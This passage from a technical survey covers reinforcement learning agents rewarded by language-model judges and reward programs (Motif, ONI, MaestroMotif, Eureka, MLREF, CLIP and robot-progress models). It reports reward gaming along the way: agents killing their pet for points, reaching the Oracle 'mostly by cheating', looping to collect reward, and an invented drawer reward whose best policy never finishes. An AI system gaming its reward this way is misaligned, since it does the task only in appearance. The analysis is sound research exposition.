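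The staircase tasks, which give a reward only when the agent reaches a certain level of the dungeon, are a better test of progress. Klissarov and colleagues compared Motif with agents that had only the task's reward, and with a standard method that adds a bonus for unfamiliar observations. For level 2, Motif learned faster, but the novelty bonus led to a higher final success rate. For levels 3 and 4, both baselines had a success rate of zero, while Motif made substantial progress even without the task's reward. Some additional baselines in the paper's appendix made gains on the level 4 task, but only when they also received the task's reward. Motif also passed the success test for a harder task, finding a character called the Oracle, but mostly by cheating.

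The clearest difference in behaviour concerns the pet. The player starts with a kitten or a little dog, which helps by fighting monsters. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4 per cent of games. The game awards points for the kill, and a dead pet can't take later kills from the agent. Agents trained on the judge's reward killed it in 33.4 per cent of games, although they scored higher. This rate varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Few people would kill a pet for points, and the prompt didn't mention pets, so the judge's preference against killing them seems to come from its general knowledge. A third is still a high rate given this preference, and the missing penalties may be part of the reason.

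### How good the judge and the data need to be

Klissarov and colleagues found that larger judges produced better agents. Success at reaching level 3 rose from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13- and 70-billion versions, and only the largest led agents to find the Oracle consistently. But when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, a later series, they saw no significant difference between judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the score and Oracle tasks. This suggests that a judge needs only a certain amount of knowledge for these tasks, and that by 2024 quite small models had it. The tasks cover only the early part of the game, where the same few kinds of message recur, so a larger model's knowledge might matter more at deeper levels of the dungeon.

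The researchers also tested how much the reward depended on good data. In one test they removed every pair with a message from an episode that had scored above a limit, leaving only weak play. In another they removed the best and worst episodes, which made the data less varied. Performance hardly dropped with a score limit of 700 or with the top and bottom quarters removed, each of which left about 100,000 pairs. It collapsed with a limit of 400 or with the top and bottom 35 per cent removed. Those stricter filters left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, so these tests can't separate the effect of poor play from that of too few comparisons.

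It makes sense that weak play is good enough, because the judge does not imitate the players. It needs examples of events such as doors opening and monsters dying, and even bad players produce some. Motif's agents performed considerably better than the agents that had produced the data, in some cases twice as well.

Zheng and colleagues object that the agents that produced the messages had learned from the game score, which is a fairly dense reward, and had used a billion steps that do not appear in Motif's training curves. On the staircase tasks, Motif therefore benefited indirectly from a reward that its baselines never had. If the only reward were for reaching a distant goal, there might be no agent that could produce a varied dataset. The tests with weaker data soften this objection but do not remove it, because even the episodes that scored below 700 came from agents being trained on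 the score.

### Paying for the door instead of the room

Opening a door in NetHack is useful only because there is usually something behind it, such as a room, some gold or a staircase. The judge learned this from its training text, and "The door opens." has one of the highest scores. Klissarov and colleagues call this kind of reward anticipatory because the agent receives it for an event that tends to lead to something good, before the good thing happens.

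An agent with a novelty bonus learns less directly that opening doors is useful. It opens a door by chance, walks through it, and receives a bonus in the new room some steps later. The learning algorithm then has to work out which of the recent actions led to the bonus, a problem known as credit assignment. This may have to happen many times before the agent connects the bonus with the door. Motif gives the reward as soon as the door opens, so the algorithm can immediately reinforce the action that opened it.

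This makes the reward resemble a value function, which gives the return an agent can expect from a state onwards. If a room with a reward of 1 lies ten steps beyond a closed door and γ is 0.99, the value of standing at the open door is at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, even though the agent has not yet received any reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms normally estimate such values from experience, which is slow when rewards are rare. The judge's guess gives them an estimate before they have that experience.

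Motif never takes back a reward, whereas potential-based reward shaping cancels the reward for opening a door when the agent closes it again. Motif therefore lacks the mathematical guarantee that its reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and an agent could in principle keep collecting reward for promising events without ever following them up. The cubed count is a practical fix that limits how much reward the agent can collect this way, but it doesn't provide the guarantee.

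### Is judging easier than acting?

Klissarov and colleagues use a language model's knowledge, such as that doors lead somewhere, to train another agent instead of letting the model play. They justify this with the principle that it is often easier to evaluate something than to generate it. Mila's *Motif*, a post from the Quebec institute where some of the researchers work, explains that the model only has to classify an event as good or bad. It does not have to interpret every detail of the screen or choose which key to press.

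Their evidence for this was thin. The language model they tried as a policy made no progress, but they acknowledged that more work on the prompt might have helped. In their 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues again found that language models produced useful rewards but failed as policies, even though GPT-4o chose the actions and the judges were open models such as Llama 3. They suggested that the models had a poor grasp of the available actions and their effects.

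A more recent experiment supports that explanation. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 played NetHack either by choosing single game commands, such as a step to the left, or by choosing from 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring the level or fighting a nearby monster, which a program turned into individual commands. It reached level 4 of the dungeon in 3 per cent of episodes with single commands and 84 per cent with skills. The model had the same knowledge of NetHack both times, so much of its difficulty must have been in turning sensible intentions into long sequences of small moves. A language model that only judges play doesn't have to produce those sequences, and a trained policy is good at producing them.

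Language models have also become much better at playing NetHack directly. *BALROG* measures progress by the share of human games that were eventually won after reaching the same dungeon level and experience level. The 14 models Cupiał and colleagues tested averaged 0.69 per cent with single commands. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that the best episode on the public leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6 per cent. They gave GPT-5.6 programming tools and a searchable log of everything that had happened, and its best first episode reached 25.7 per cent. When it played the same dungeon five times and kept its log, its best result was 40.8 per cent, though by then it had a record of the dungeon. Language models can now play NetHack, but they are still a long way from winning regularly.

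None of these experiments compares judging and acting on equal terms. The policy trained on a judge's reward had 2 billion steps of practice, while the language models in these tests had little or none. The judge contributes a rough idea of which events are good, and the policy learns the rest by trial and error. It would be fairer to conclude that the two kinds of model have complementary strengths than that judging is easier in general.

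Another advantage of this division of labour is that the agent no longer needs a language model after training, and its own network is small enough to run very fast. By comparison, the language models that chose single commands for Cupiał and colleagues cost an average of $4.35 per episode, or $0.59 when they used the skills. However, a judge without information about the available actions can reward events that don't help the agent. This caused the endless loops around armour and weapons, because the judge rewarded picking up a sword, as would suit a human player, even though this agent could not wield one.

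## Updating the reward while the agent learns

Motif's reward model stays fixed once the agent starts training, but the agent keeps changing. A good enough agent reaches parts of the game that the players in the dataset seldom saw. If those players usually died before they found a shop, the dataset contains hardly any messages from shopkeepers, and the reward model's scores for such messages are little better than guesses. The agent may then learn to seek out messages that the model scores too highly.

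Researchers call this way of gathering preferences offline because they collect all the judge's preferences before training. Online methods instead query the judge about the agent's latest behaviour during training and keep updating the reward model. They don't need a varied dataset like Motif's, which may not exist for a new task.

In an appendix to their 2024 comparison of methods, Klissarov and colleagues give a theoretical reason for updating the reward. They treat the judge's reward as a heuristic h, a rough estimate of how good it is to be in a state. An agent can use h by learning from the reward

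r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)]

with the discount factor λγ instead of γ. Here r is the environment's reward, E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the possible next states, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the heuristic has no effect. At lower values the agent looks less far ahead and relies on h for the rest. If γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for 0.3 per cent of its value instead of 61 per cent, and h has to make up the difference.

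The gap between the resulting policy and the best one depends partly on the average error of the heuristic h in the states that the current policy visits. Those states change as the policy improves, so a heuristic that was accurate early in training can become what the researchers call "stale".

### A judge that works alongside the agent

Online judging is difficult because parallel games can produce steps much faster than a language model can read them. Zheng and colleagues ran 480 copies of NetHack at once, which produced about 32,000 steps a second. Their system, ONI, runs the language model on a separate machine, where it takes the newest messages from a queue. The model's answers update the reward whenever they arrive, and neither the game nor the policy waits for them.

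The judge was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which had done about as well as the 70-billion version when the researchers reran Motif. It labelled about 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps, during a training run of 2 billion steps that took 19 to 20 hours. Training ran at 80 to 95 per cent of its normal speed. Running the judge on four graphics cards instead of one produced many more labels but did not significantly improve the agents, so many of the extra labels were probably redundant.

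Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the judge's answers into a reward:

- Stored labels: the judge marks a message as helpful or unhelpful, and a table records the answer. The agent receives 1 for a message recorded as helpful and 0 for any other, including one that the judge has not read yet.
- A classifier: a small network learns to predict the judge's labels. The agent receives 1 if the network gives "helpful" a probability above 0.5.
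- A ranking model: the judge compares pairs of messages, and a reward model learns a score for each message, as in Motif.

All three divide the reward by the cube of the message count, as Motif does. The only change to the ranking model was to normalise its scores with a running average and standard deviation, because ONI's data keep growing while Motif's dataset is fixed.

With the classifier, ONI matched Motif on the game score and on reaching the staircases of levels 3 and 4. It did worse only at finding the Oracle, where it still did much better than an agent given only the task's reward. When the agents received no reward from the environment, ONI's agents did better than Motif's on three of four measures of progress, and did so without Motif's dataset.

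The ranking model brought no significant gain over the classifier, although its scores can separate a few gold pieces from a few hundred and yes-or-no labels cannot. Even the table of stored labels came close to the classifier. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because all the tasks take place early in the game, where the same messages keep coming up. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether finer scores would help an agent that got deeper into the dungeon.

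When the researchers discarded 99 per cent of the judge's labels in a test on the Oracle task, the agent using the table did much worse, while the agent using the classifier did about as well as before. If the judge has labelled "You kill the newt!" but not "You kill the jackal!", the table has no label for the second message, but a classifier can generalize to it from the first because the two are similar.

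Another test showed that the choice of messages can matter more than their number. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one copy of each message for the ranking model, the agent failed to learn. The list levelled off at about 70,000 different messages, so only about one random pair in 35,000 contained the blank message. Yet the agent sees a blank message on most of its steps, so scoring that message accurately is especially important. Keeping the duplicates fixed the problem, since common messages then appeared in many more comparisons.

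### Asking the judge to penalise repetition

Motif's message count works because NetHack repeats its messages word for word. A robot's camera may never record exactly the same image twice, so a program could not count repeats in the same way. Klissarov and colleagues therefore tried replacing the count with a change to the judge's prompt. They showed the judge pairs of sequences of NetHack observations and told it to prefer sequences with less repetition. Agents trained on these preferences did about as well as agents trained with the count.

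This worked only when the reward model took sequences as input too and the judge provided preferences during training. When either condition was missing, performance collapsed.

The first condition follows from a limit of Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current observation. The message "The door opens." is the same the first time and the tenth, so a Markovian reward function must give it the same reward both times. Suppose the judge prefers a sequence in which the agent opens a door and finds a staircase to one in which it repeatedly opens and closes the same door. A reward model that scores one message at a time can lower the score of "The door opens.", but this also penalises the useful first opening. If the model takes the whole sequence as input, it can penalise only the loop.

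Online preferences are needed because a dataset collected in advance, even one with repetitive sequences, would contain only the loops of earlier agents. A new agent that learns to avoid those loops may find another, perhaps involving a fountain instead of a door, and the reward model may not recognize it as repetitive. An online judge compares the new loop with other behaviour soon after the agent adopts it, and the next update lowers the loop's reward. Klissarov and colleagues likewise attribute the collapse to frequent changes in the policy.

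The experiment covers a single game and would be hard to reproduce exactly. The paper's appendix includes a prompt for the online version, but it is the same as the ordinary NetHack prompt and doesn't mention repetition.

History can also help a judge that looks at images. A picture of a robot arm at the end of an attempt doesn't show how the arm got there. *VARP* (2025) added a sketch of the arm's path to the final image. For pairs of attempts that ended in nearly the same state, this raised the accuracy of the judge's preferences from 68 to 84 per cent.

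### Separate rewards for separate skills

Some tasks ask for different behaviour at different times. A player who has to visit a side branch of the dungeon and then return to the main one must sometimes go down and sometimes up, so a single reward for stairs will be wrong half the time. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, trained five skills, each with its own reward:

- the Discoverer explores the current level, fights and collects items;
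- the Descender looks for stairs down;
- the Ascender looks for stairs up;
- the Merchant deals with shopkeepers;
- the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items carry a curse.

The prompts for the five rewards differ only in a sentence or two describing the preferred behaviour. The researchers used Motif's method to turn each prompt into a reward, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge.

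At first the judge received only NetHack's messages, which didn't contain enough context. For example, a message about a staircase doesn't show whether the player has just gone up or down. The researchers added the dungeon level and the player's experience level, but a player on level 3 might have come from level 2 or level 4. So they also gave the judge the differences between the current state and the state 100 steps earlier, which includes history without a long prompt. Without the player's statistics, performance fell to almost 30 per cent of the full system's, and leaving out only the differences caused a similar drop.

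MaestroMotif still gathered its preferences offline. To address gaps in the data, it added recordings of human games, which show behavior that a half-trained agent would never produce. The recordings had no rewards or actions, but judging requires neither, and they improved the results. Where recordings of good players exist, they are an alternative to online judging.

A larger Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, wrote short programs to choose among the five skills. These programs determine when each skill can start, when it should stop, and which one comes next. The model also wrote a test that simulates a few turns, checked whether the skills came up in a sensible order, and revised its program up to three times. For a new task, the model only writes a new program, and the skills need no further training.

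The skills had to learn in the same episodes. The Merchant can't practise until the player reaches a shop, and when the researchers trained each skill in separate episodes, most failed to learn. In shared episodes, the simpler skills improved first and brought the player to places where the others could practise.

The table shows how often each method reached three places in the dungeon. The Gnomish Mines are a side branch, Minetown is a settlement inside them, and Delphi is the Oracle's level.

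| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the task | Agent trained on the task's reward and the game score | Language model choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif could occasionally follow longer instructions. One task was to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and only then go to Delphi. It succeeded in 7.9 per cent of attempts, and the other methods that took instructions in words never did. Adding all of MaestroMotif's prompts to Motif's didn't help Motif, which suggests that the division into skills made the difference.

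However, the researchers chose both the skills and the tasks, and the two fit each other closely. One task, for example, counts transactions with shopkeepers, which the Merchant skill is designed for. A task that needed a sixth skill would require a new reward and more training.

### When there is nothing worth comparing

An online judge has most trouble at the start of training, when all of the agent's behaviour is bad. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows two early attempts by a simulated robot arm to press a button. The arm drifts upwards in one and moves left and backwards in the other. Neither attempt gets near the button, and it is hard to say which is better, a problem the researchers call query ambiguity. When GPT-4o-mini was given such attempts as lists of coordinates, its preferences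 agreed with the task's true reward only 58.2 per cent of the time, and the arm never learned the task.

They first asked the judge about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. This raised accuracy to 64.8 per cent, but the arm still failed. They then had the language model write out the coordinates of a better attempt from the same starting point, and trained the reward model to prefer this imagined attempt to the real one. Accuracy on the real pairs rose to 72.3 per cent. The judge and its instructions for comparing pairs had not changed, but the arm had improved and its attempts had become easier to tell apart.

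An imagined attempt may show the arm moving in ways that no motor could produce. This does little harm because the reward model scores each position separately, so it only has to learn which positions are closer to success. However, agents that learned only from imagined attempts often improved quickly and then became unstable.

The full method, RL-SaLLM-F, used 2,000 queries per task. Across eight tasks, it performed about as well overall as a method whose preferences came from the true reward, though it learned more slowly on some. *PRIMT* (2025) also uses attempts written by a language model. It found that even unsuccessful attempts are useful early on, because they head towards the goal and the judge can prefer them to random motion.

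Some methods learn from a store of past steps called a replay buffer. Each stored step includes a reward, which becomes out of date when the reward model changes. The usual solution is to recompute every stored reward after each update. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2026) does this for an agent that controls traffic, so that the agent never learns from two versions of the reward at once.

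The early problem is just as serious for judges that look at images. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, call it a bootstrapping paradox, because the agent needs a reward to produce behaviour worth comparing, but the reward has to come from such comparisons. To measure how much the judge's answers depend on visible differences, they showed five vision-language models pairs of frames from recorded demonstrations. When the frames were at most five steps apart, the models made no choice 76 per cent of the time, and only about 62 per cent of the choices they did make were right. At 11 to 20 steps apart, they still made no choice 67 per cent of the time, but 97 per cent of their choices were right.

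SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict whether the judge will answer. It multiplies this probability by an estimate of how much the reward model would learn from the answer, and favours pairs with a high product. A very informative pair with a 10 per cent chance of an answer ranks below one that is half as informative but has an 80 per cent chance. To start the agent's training, a vision-language model writes a rough reward function as code, for example one that rewards the arm for approaching the drawer handle. When the agent stops improving on this reward, SPEAR switches to the one learned from preferences.

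SPEAR's final success rate averaged 88.9 per cent across six simulated tasks, compared with 65.1 per cent for an earlier method that chose its pairs at random. About 70 per cent of the gain came from two tasks, opening a drawer and pressing a button. On the drawer task, even without the warm-up reward, SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach 30 per cent success, while the earlier method needed 1,640.

In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) had a small image-and-text model label most pairs and queried the expensive judge only when the small model was uncertain. This cut queries to the judge by up to 80 per cent with no loss of performance.

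Even with better queries, an agent whose reward is learned online spends part of its training without a good reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) learns a potential from a judge's preferences during training. Its agents learned faster than agents with a sparse reward, but the researchers don't expect them to match agents with a dense reward from the beginning.

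That requirement was small enough for Wu and colleagues to train a real robot arm from scratch. It learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, with 500 to 720 comparisons for each task. At about a second per step, this took three and a half to five hours of movement. A person had to put the object back by hand after every attempt.

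## Rewards written as code and rewards from text-image similarity

SPEAR first trains its agents on a rough reward program written by a vision-language model, then switches to preferences. Other methods use such a program throughout training. The language model writes the program before the first episode, and after that the reward takes very little computation. In principle, a single reply from the model is enough to produce a good reward program, whereas Motif needed half a million replies from its judge.

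### Templates and hand-written parts

Language to Rewards, a system from 2023, gave the language model little freedom. One prompt had it fill in a template describing the motion, and a second had it turn the description into calls to reward terms that a person had already written. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, rebuilt the system to compare it with their own. For a simulated humanoid that had to run as fast as possible, the rebuilt version produced three calls, which add up to

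r = −|h − 1.1| − |v − 3.6| − |θ|

where h is the height of the torso, v its speed and θ its angle to the target. The agent did no better than one trained directly on the task's score. The formula is a poor translation of "as fast as possible", because the agent loses reward for exceeding a speed of 3.6. The only speed term available was one for matching a target speed, but the language model chose the target itself, and an unreachably high one would have rewarded every gain in speed.

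Text2Reward, also from 2023, writes the whole reward function from the user's request and the environment's source code, without such a template, and revises it when a person comments on the result, as Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) explain in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. These revisions require someone to keep watching the agent.

### How Eureka searches

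Eureka replaces the person's comments with statistics from training. It works in rounds:

1. A script copies the part of the environment's source code that defines the state variables, without any existing reward code, and adds a description of the task.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each returns a total and a list of the components that make it up.
3. An agent trains in simulation on each function that runs without an error.
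4. The task's own score, for example whether a cabinet door is open wide enough, determines which of the 16 was best.
5. GPT-4 receives the best function, along with figures showing how each component and the score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, Eureka keeps the function with the highest score. This automates the trial and error in the designer's search for R*, described at the start of this report. One search takes up to 80 training runs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for every task. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics cards.

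Writing 16 functions at a time makes it unlikely that programming errors will crash them all. If each function had a 70 per cent chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3 per cent. In every environment, at least one function from the first round ran.

The prompt also contains advice on reading the figures. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes during training, the agent can't improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. When the researchers supplied only the task's score, without the components, Eureka's results on the nine standard tasks fell by 28.6 per cent on average. Two rounds of 16 functions also beat a single round of 32, so revision helps even when the total number of functions is the same.

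### A short program with a mistake in it

Here is an invented reward function for a robot arm that has to open a drawer:

```python
def compute_reward(hand_pos, handle_pos, drawer_opening):
    distance = norm(hand_pos - handle_pos)
    reach = exp(-10 * distance)       # 1 when the hand is at the handle
    opening = drawer_opening / 0.4    # 1 when the drawer is fully open
    total = reach + opening
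    return total, {"reach": reach, "opening": opening}
```

Each line is reasonable, but if an episode lasts up to 500 steps and ends as soon as the drawer is fully open, the best policy is never to finish. An arm that finishes at step 100 collects at most 200. An arm that pulls the drawer 95 per cent open and then holds the handle collects about 1.95 on each of the remaining 400 steps, or another 780. Most participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment made the same kind of mistake by rewarding good states without considering how the rewards add up.

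A language model could easily make this mistake in Eureka, because the script copies only the code for the state variables, which may not include the rule that ends an episode. The mistake would be visible in the training figures, since both components would be high while the success rate stayed near zero. Without a separate measure of success, the high reward would make training appear to be working. One repair is to treat the total as a potential and reward only changes in it.

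Ma and colleagues show a faulty first draft of a reward function for a robot hand that has to turn an object. It adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earns more reward by staying away from the object. A revised version uses exp(−10 × distance) instead, which is highest when the fingertip touches the object.

### Eureka against human-written rewards

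The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks such as balancing a pole, hovering a quadcopter and making a humanoid run. The other 20 needed two robot hands, for example to throw and catch an object, unscrew a bottle cap or pour from a kettle. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the rewards used for comparison.

Eureka's functions matched or beat the human-written ones on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. The paper's summary describes this as outperforming human experts on 83 per cent of tasks, but that figure (24 of 29) includes ties. The average improvement was 52 per cent, after the researchers capped each task's score so that a few very large gains would not dominate.

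The comparison is unfair in both directions. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose its reward functions using the same score as the comparison, with up to 400 training runs per task. We don't know how well the human designers would have done with the same number of runs.

Most of Eureka's functions correlated only weakly with the human-written ones. A few correlated negatively and still produced much better agents, which fits Singh, Lewis and Barto's point that a reward need not resemble the designer's measure of success. When Eureka started from a human-written function instead of from scratch, it beat both that function and its usual result on every task tried. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but worse at combining them into a reward.

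Eureka also helped with a task that had no human-written reward, spinning a pen in a five-fingered hand. An agent first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. It could then spin the pen many times in a row. Agents trained on only one of the two stages never completed a spin.

In a final experiment, a person's plain comments replaced the statistics, and the humanoid learned to run more steadily but slightly more slowly. Of 20 people who compared videos, a large majority preferred this agent to the one with the best score. The score measured only speed, so searching for a higher score would not have favoured the steadier run.

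### Reusing good parts, and working without a score

Eureka rewrites the whole function in each round, so it can lose a good component along the way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, keep the components in a pool of named modules instead. The reward is a weighted sum

R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + …

in which each module m deals with one aspect of the task. Between rounds, a language model can add, delete, modify or completely replace individual modules. The weights depend partly on the model's opinion of each module and partly on how closely the module's reward rose and fell with the task's score during training. If every new version scores clearly worse than the best so far, MLREF goes back to the previous pool.

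Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and with RF-Agent, which searches a branching tree of reward programs. All three used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 80 training runs per task. On seven tasks with single robots or hands, MLREF's average score was 25.2 per cent higher than that of RF-Agent, the better of the other two methods. On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF averaged 0.708, Eureka 0.664 and RF-Agent 0.651.

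The second result is fragile. MLREF was best on only two of the ten tasks, and its lead over Eureka shrinks from 4.4 points to less than one if one task, lifting a pot, is left out. Results also vary widely between tasks. On pouring from a kettle, RF-Agent's reward led to success every time and Eureka's only 44 per cent of the time. The evidence that MLREF improves more steadily is stronger. Eureka's best function got sharply worse after the first round of a catching task, while MLREF kept improving on average over the whole search.

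Both systems still need a person to write the score that ranks the candidates, and for a new task that can be nearly as hard as writing the reward. LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls, needs neither a human-written score nor source code. It starts from a plain-language description of the robot and its goal. Language models write the reward functions, then devise measures of success and use them to rank the trained agents from the recorded data.

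In experiments, LEARN-Opt's best reward functions matched or beat Eureka's, and cheap language models could find functions as good as those from larger models. But the average candidate failed, so the search had to run several times. Having language models write both the reward and the test is also risky, because a bad agent will pass the test if the models misinterpret the task in the same way both times.

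All of these programs need state variables as input. A simulator can supply `drawer_opening` exactly, but a real robot may have only a camera, in which case the reward has to be computed from images. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, point out that most methods of this kind assume state information that is often unavailable outside simulation. The search also depends on a simulator fast enough for dozens of training runs.

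### Matching an image to a sentence

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. They learned from a huge collection of captioned images, and training pushed the vector of each image towards the vector of its caption. If g is the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and x is the vector for the current camera image, the simplest reward is their cosine similarity:

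r = (g · x) / (‖g‖ ‖x‖)

The cosine similarity between the vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP processes the sentence once and each image once. Nobody has to write a parser or a caption, or train a reward model.

The trouble is that x also reflects the floor, the lighting and everything else in the picture. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a correction that uses a second sentence describing the ordinary situation, such as "a humanoid robot". Let b be its vector, scale all the vectors to length 1, and let p be the point nearest to x on the straight line through b and g. The corrected reward is

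r = 1 − ½‖αp + (1 − α)x − g‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 this is just the cosine similarity, because ‖x − g‖² equals 2 − 2(g · x) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 only the position along the line from "robot" to "kneeling robot" counts.

An invented example with three-dimensional vectors shows the effect. Let b be (1, 0, 0) and g be (0.8, 0.6, 0), and let the third number represent the floor's appearance.

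| Image | Vector x | Reward at α = 0 | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling on an unusual floor | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Standing on the usual floor | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Plain similarity gives these two images the same score, but the corrected reward gives them different scores. Full correction is risky, though, because the line between two short sentences may miss something important about the task. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most correction strengths between 0 and 1 worked better than either extreme.

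### What the humanoid learned

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to perform eight poses, each described in a single sentence. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as a success if they judged that the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. It succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

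All these results use the similarity without the correction. The researchers tested the correction on kneeling, where it brought the rewards closer to human labels of individual images. But the agent already knelt every time without it, so this test couldn't show whether the correction leads to better agents.

The robot may have failed to cross its arms because that pose looks much like ordinary standing and CLIP did not register the difference. It may have failed to stand on one leg because its round feet make that impossible.

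The simulation's appearance had a large effect on the results. With the original colours and camera, the robot knelt in 36 per cent of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100. In a simpler task, a car had to climb a hill drawn as a bare line, and no agent learned to do this until the researchers added textures to the hill and the car. CLIP was trained mostly on ordinary pictures, which look quite different from schematic drawings.

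The size of the CLIP model also mattered. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four versions, and the other three had a success rate of zero. Agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it was little help in predicting the size at which training would begin to work. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents.

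Poses suit rewards from text-image similarity because one picture is enough to show success. If the user asks a robot to open a drawer and shut it again, a picture of the closed drawer can't show whether the robot did so or never touched it. An agent may also earn false positive rewards for positions that only resemble the goal.

### Comparing two images

RL-VLM-F also needs only images and a sentence describing the goal. It gives a vision-language model the goal and two images from the agent's attempts, asks which image is closer to the goal, and trains a reward model on the answers. Motif's procedure is similar but uses game messages instead of images. CLIP processes the image and the sentence separately and always returns a number, even when that number is meaningless. The vision-language model in RL-VLM-F receives both images at once, so it can compare the details that distinguish them,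 such as whether a gripper is touching a handle.

RL-VLM-F trains a separate reward model for each task, so every new task needs a new round of comparisons. For this reason, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) class it as a single-task method in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Much of the recent work on robots aims instead for a model that can evaluate tasks it wasn't trained on.

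### Judging a robot's progress

In early 2026, general-purpose models were not yet reliable enough for this. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 vision-language models rate 2,831 robot videos from 1 to 5, and none did well across all tasks. Collections of robot videos contain few failures to learn from, so the researchers created some by pairing successful videos with instructions the robot had not carried out and by cutting other videos short to show only part of the task. Two fairly small models trained on 45,000 scored examples ranked first and fourth.

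Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the reward model's accuracy and the trained agent's success across three simulated tasks. Kwon and colleagues, however, found that accuracy was a poor guide to the agent's success when they used yes-or-no labels. The type of label may explain the difference, because in Lee and colleagues' simulations a model trained to rate progress produced much better agents than one trained only to classify whether the robot had succeeded.

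Robometer combines ratings with comparisons. It learns from more than a million recordings of robots and people, including many failures. In a successful recording, it treats the share of time elapsed as the share of the task completed. Elapsed time doesn't measure progress in a failed recording, so Robometer learns only that the recording is worse than a success at the same task.

Liang and colleagues tested how well models ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean 82 per cent of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. A version of Robometer that learned only from elapsed time scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54 even without failed recordings, so much of Robometer's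 improvement over the time-only version came from the comparisons.

Prompted models with no special training did much worse in this test. GPT-5 mini, which had to estimate progress from shuffled frames, scored 0.19. *TOPReward* (2026) scored 0.13. It uses the probability that a model assigns to the answer that the robot has completed the task, rather than asking for a number, which many models produce badly. Kwon and colleagues had suggested something similar for their judge.

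Better ordering did carry over to training. A real robot arm succeeded at a simple task in 20 per cent of attempts before training, 55 per cent after training with RoboReward's ratings and 85 per cent after training with Robometer's. The training took at most 45 minutes. Each figure rests on only 20 attempts, but the researchers traced RoboReward's weaker result to a specific fault, which was that it often gave the highest rating for picking up the wrong object.

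However, elapsed time is a questionable proxy for progress. A model trained on it may predict progress whenever the arm keeps moving. In one test, the robot lifted a fork and dropped it outside the box where it belonged. After the drop, Robometer estimated progress at 71 per cent, but the correct value was zero.

That example comes from *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from MLREF's. The model, also called Yuheng, receives several pictures from one successful demonstration, each marked with a percentage, and places the current image on that scale. The marked pictures specify how much progress each moment represents, which a sentence describing the task leaves open. Touching the drawer, for example, could count as 20 or 60 per cent of closing it. When the researchers changed the mark on the middle picture from 20 to 60 per cent, Yuheng's estimate for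 that moment rose from 20.3 to 59.9 per cent.

They tested it on 1,101 attempts at 90 unfamiliar tasks, and 60 per cent of the attempts were unsuccessful. The table shows the average error in the estimated progress and how often the final estimate fell in the correct third of the scale (failure, partial success or success).

| Model | Pictures for reference | Average error, percentage points | Final outcome correct |
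|---|---|---|---|
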